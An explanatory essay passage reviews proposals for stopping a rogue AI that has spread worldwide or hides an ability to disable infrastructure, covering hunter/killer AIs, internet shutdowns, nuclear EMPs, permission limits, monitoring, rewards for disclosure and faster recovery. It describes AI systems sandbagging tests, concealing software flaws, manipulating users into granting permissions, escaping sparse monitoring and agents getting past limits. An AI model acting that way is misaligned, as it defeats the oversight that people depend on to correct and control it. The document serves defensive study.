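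The most targeted option is a "hunter/killer" AI that would spread through computer networks, find the rogue AI and remove it. It would need strong hacking skills and would have to stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements conflict, because the limits that keep it under control might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. One advantage is that governments could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power.

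A cruder alternative is what Vermeer calls "digital vermin", software that would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and presumably other people's as well. Ideally, it would have an off switch for after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find and use the switch.

Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet, either by disrupting the systems that direct its traffic or by disconnecting its physical links. The first would require control over many organisations, some of them abroad, and a clever AI might find other routes. The second would be difficult because there are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Even if a shutdown worked, it would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it from every infected computer while coordinating without the internet.

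The last resort is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. The strongest part of each pulse covers roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions. Vermeer doubts that the pulses would reliably destroy the right computers, because buildings provide shielding and data centres may provide more than most. The explosions could also do enormous damage to power grids, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a nuclear war and respond with their own nuclear weapons.

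Shutting down the internet and setting off electromagnetic pulses would themselves disable infrastructure. Against an AI that has only threatened to do the same, they might carry out its threat for it. Suppose that an internet shutdown would cost $20 billion and would certainly prevent an AI from causing a $100 billion blackout. If the AI has a 5% chance of causing the blackout, the shutdown prevents an expected loss of only $5 billion. It would be worth the cost only if the chance were above 20%. (Vermeer has far worse threats in mind, for which the sums would look different.)

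Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not stop an AI that has spread around the world, so preventing that spread is very important. He also thinks countries could respond faster and with less damage if they planned together beforehand. An AI that secretly held the ability to disable infrastructure might still be running only on its developer's computers, in which case nobody else would need to shut theirs down.

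### Limits and motives

Measures that people could take earlier act on different parts of an AI's ability, or on its reasons for using it.

| Measure | Skill | Means | Prepared access | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving hacking skills out of training | Reduced | No change | Harder to get | No change |
| Limiting tools and permissions | No change | Reduced | Harder to get | No change |
| Repairing flaws and removing footholds | No change | No change | Reduced | No change |
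| Training an AI to have safer motives | No change | No change | No change | Reduced |
| Rewarding an AI for cooperating | No change | May increase | The AI may disclose it | Reduced |
| Restoring services faster | No change | No change | No change | May be reduced |

Carlsmith describes the first three kinds of measures as restrictions on an AI's options. They are attractive because they can work even if the AI has bad motives. Reducing a model's hacking skill also makes it worse at finding flaws for defenders to repair, so developers and security companies both have reasons to object. Limits on tools have less of a drawback, because a developer can loosen them for well-supervised customers.

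Monitoring an AI's actions is another way to restrict its options, but people can easily miss forbidden actions. If an AI needs only five forbidden actions to escape, and people check one action in a thousand at random, there is a 99.5% chance that they check none of the five (0.999<sup>5</sup>). Checking every action would avoid this, but it costs more, and the checks might still come too late if the AI acts quickly.

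Carlsmith thinks the biggest difficulty is that a superintelligent AI could use strategies that people could not foresee or recognise as they happened. People couldn't be confident of blocking these without help from other AI systems that were extremely capable and trustworthy. He therefore thinks restrictions are most promising for AI systems that are less than superintelligent. Those systems could help researchers learn to shape motives reliably, which he thinks people will probably need to do before they build a superintelligence. Until then, he recommends restricting AI systems and shaping their motives as fully as possible.

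An AI could be superhuman at hacking long before it was superhuman at everything else. Carlsmith acknowledges that weaker systems with uneven skills might also find strategies that people can't detect. This matters for control because the limits on a hacking model are largely software, and the model is best at finding flaws in software. OpenAI's agents got past such limits to reach Hugging Face.

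Shaping an AI's motives so that it doesn't want to disable infrastructure makes it safer, even if it has an undiscovered ability to do so. But people have to judge its motives from its behaviour and internals, and neither is a reliable guide yet. A mistake in training could also affect every copy of the AI.

People can also make cooperation more attractive to an AI without changing what it wants. For a held ability, Carlsmith's most useful suggestion is to reward an AI for admitting that it has been hiding something. An AI that had deliberately failed a test could prove it by passing the test, and one that had kept software flaws secret could list them. The developer could then repair the flaws, which would remove the access the AI had prepared.

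The AI would have to believe the offer. Testers often deceive models, for example by presenting them with fake opportunities to misbehave, so a model may reasonably mistake a real offer for another test. Carlsmith suggests reserving a communication channel in which people never lie to the AI. The reward must also be safe to give, since extra computers would make the AI more powerful. If an AI could easily take whatever people offered it, the offer would make little difference.

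Carlsmith is much more reluctant to threaten AI systems with punishment than to withhold a reward from them, which is more like no longer paying a plumber who had tried to steal. He thinks AI systems may matter morally, and he fears a future in which powerful agents routinely threaten each other and sometimes carry out the threats. People and AI systems could then each use the power to hurt to influence the other.

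Stix and colleagues focus on where companies use an AI system, what it can reach and what it is allowed to do there. They leave motives aside for now because people understand too little about AI systems' capabilities and tendencies. A company would first decide whether the setting is high-stakes, as critical infrastructure is, and examine how a failure could spread to other systems. It would then ask whether the AI needs each tool, list every action the tool makes possible, and give the AI only the permissions its work requires. Stix and colleagues also warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions.

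One of the 300 water companies using the same model might let the model adjust pumps only within a narrow range and require an engineer to approve a shutdown. This would limit what the model could do at that company, but no single company could examine how failures might combine across all 300.

Lower permissions also do nothing about flaws the model already knows. They make the model slower and less useful, since people have to approve some of its work. A company that follows the proposal could therefore lose business to one that doesn't, and this economic pressure to give AI more access is a serious problem for the proposal.

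### Faster recovery

People can make a secret ability less harmful without detecting it. Spare transformers, paper instructions and engineers who regularly practise running equipment by hand would shorten a blackout, whether an AI or a storm caused it. They would also reduce an AI's leverage, because people have less reason to give in to a threat of three days without power than to a threat of three months.

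In GovAI's scenario of a week-long blackout, restoring power after three days would avoid 400 million person-days of outage, saving about $57 billion. Using the previous section's invented 0.5% yearly chance of such an attack, faster recovery would be worth nearly $290 million a year against that attack alone. The spare parts that speed recovery would also help after hurricanes.

Faster recovery costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Electricity companies and their customers may object to paying for transformers that sit in a warehouse. Faster recovery would also make some of the drastic remedies less harmful. Vermeer expects a sudden internet shutdown to cause massive harm partly because so many services depend on the internet and have not prepared to work without it. A water company that could run its pumps offline would be less vulnerable if an AI attacked the network or a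 government shut the network down to stop the AI.

The spare equipment has to be different enough from what it replaces that the same attack wouldn't work on it. If an AI destroyed a transformer through a flaw in the transformer's control system, a replacement with the same control system could fail in the same way.
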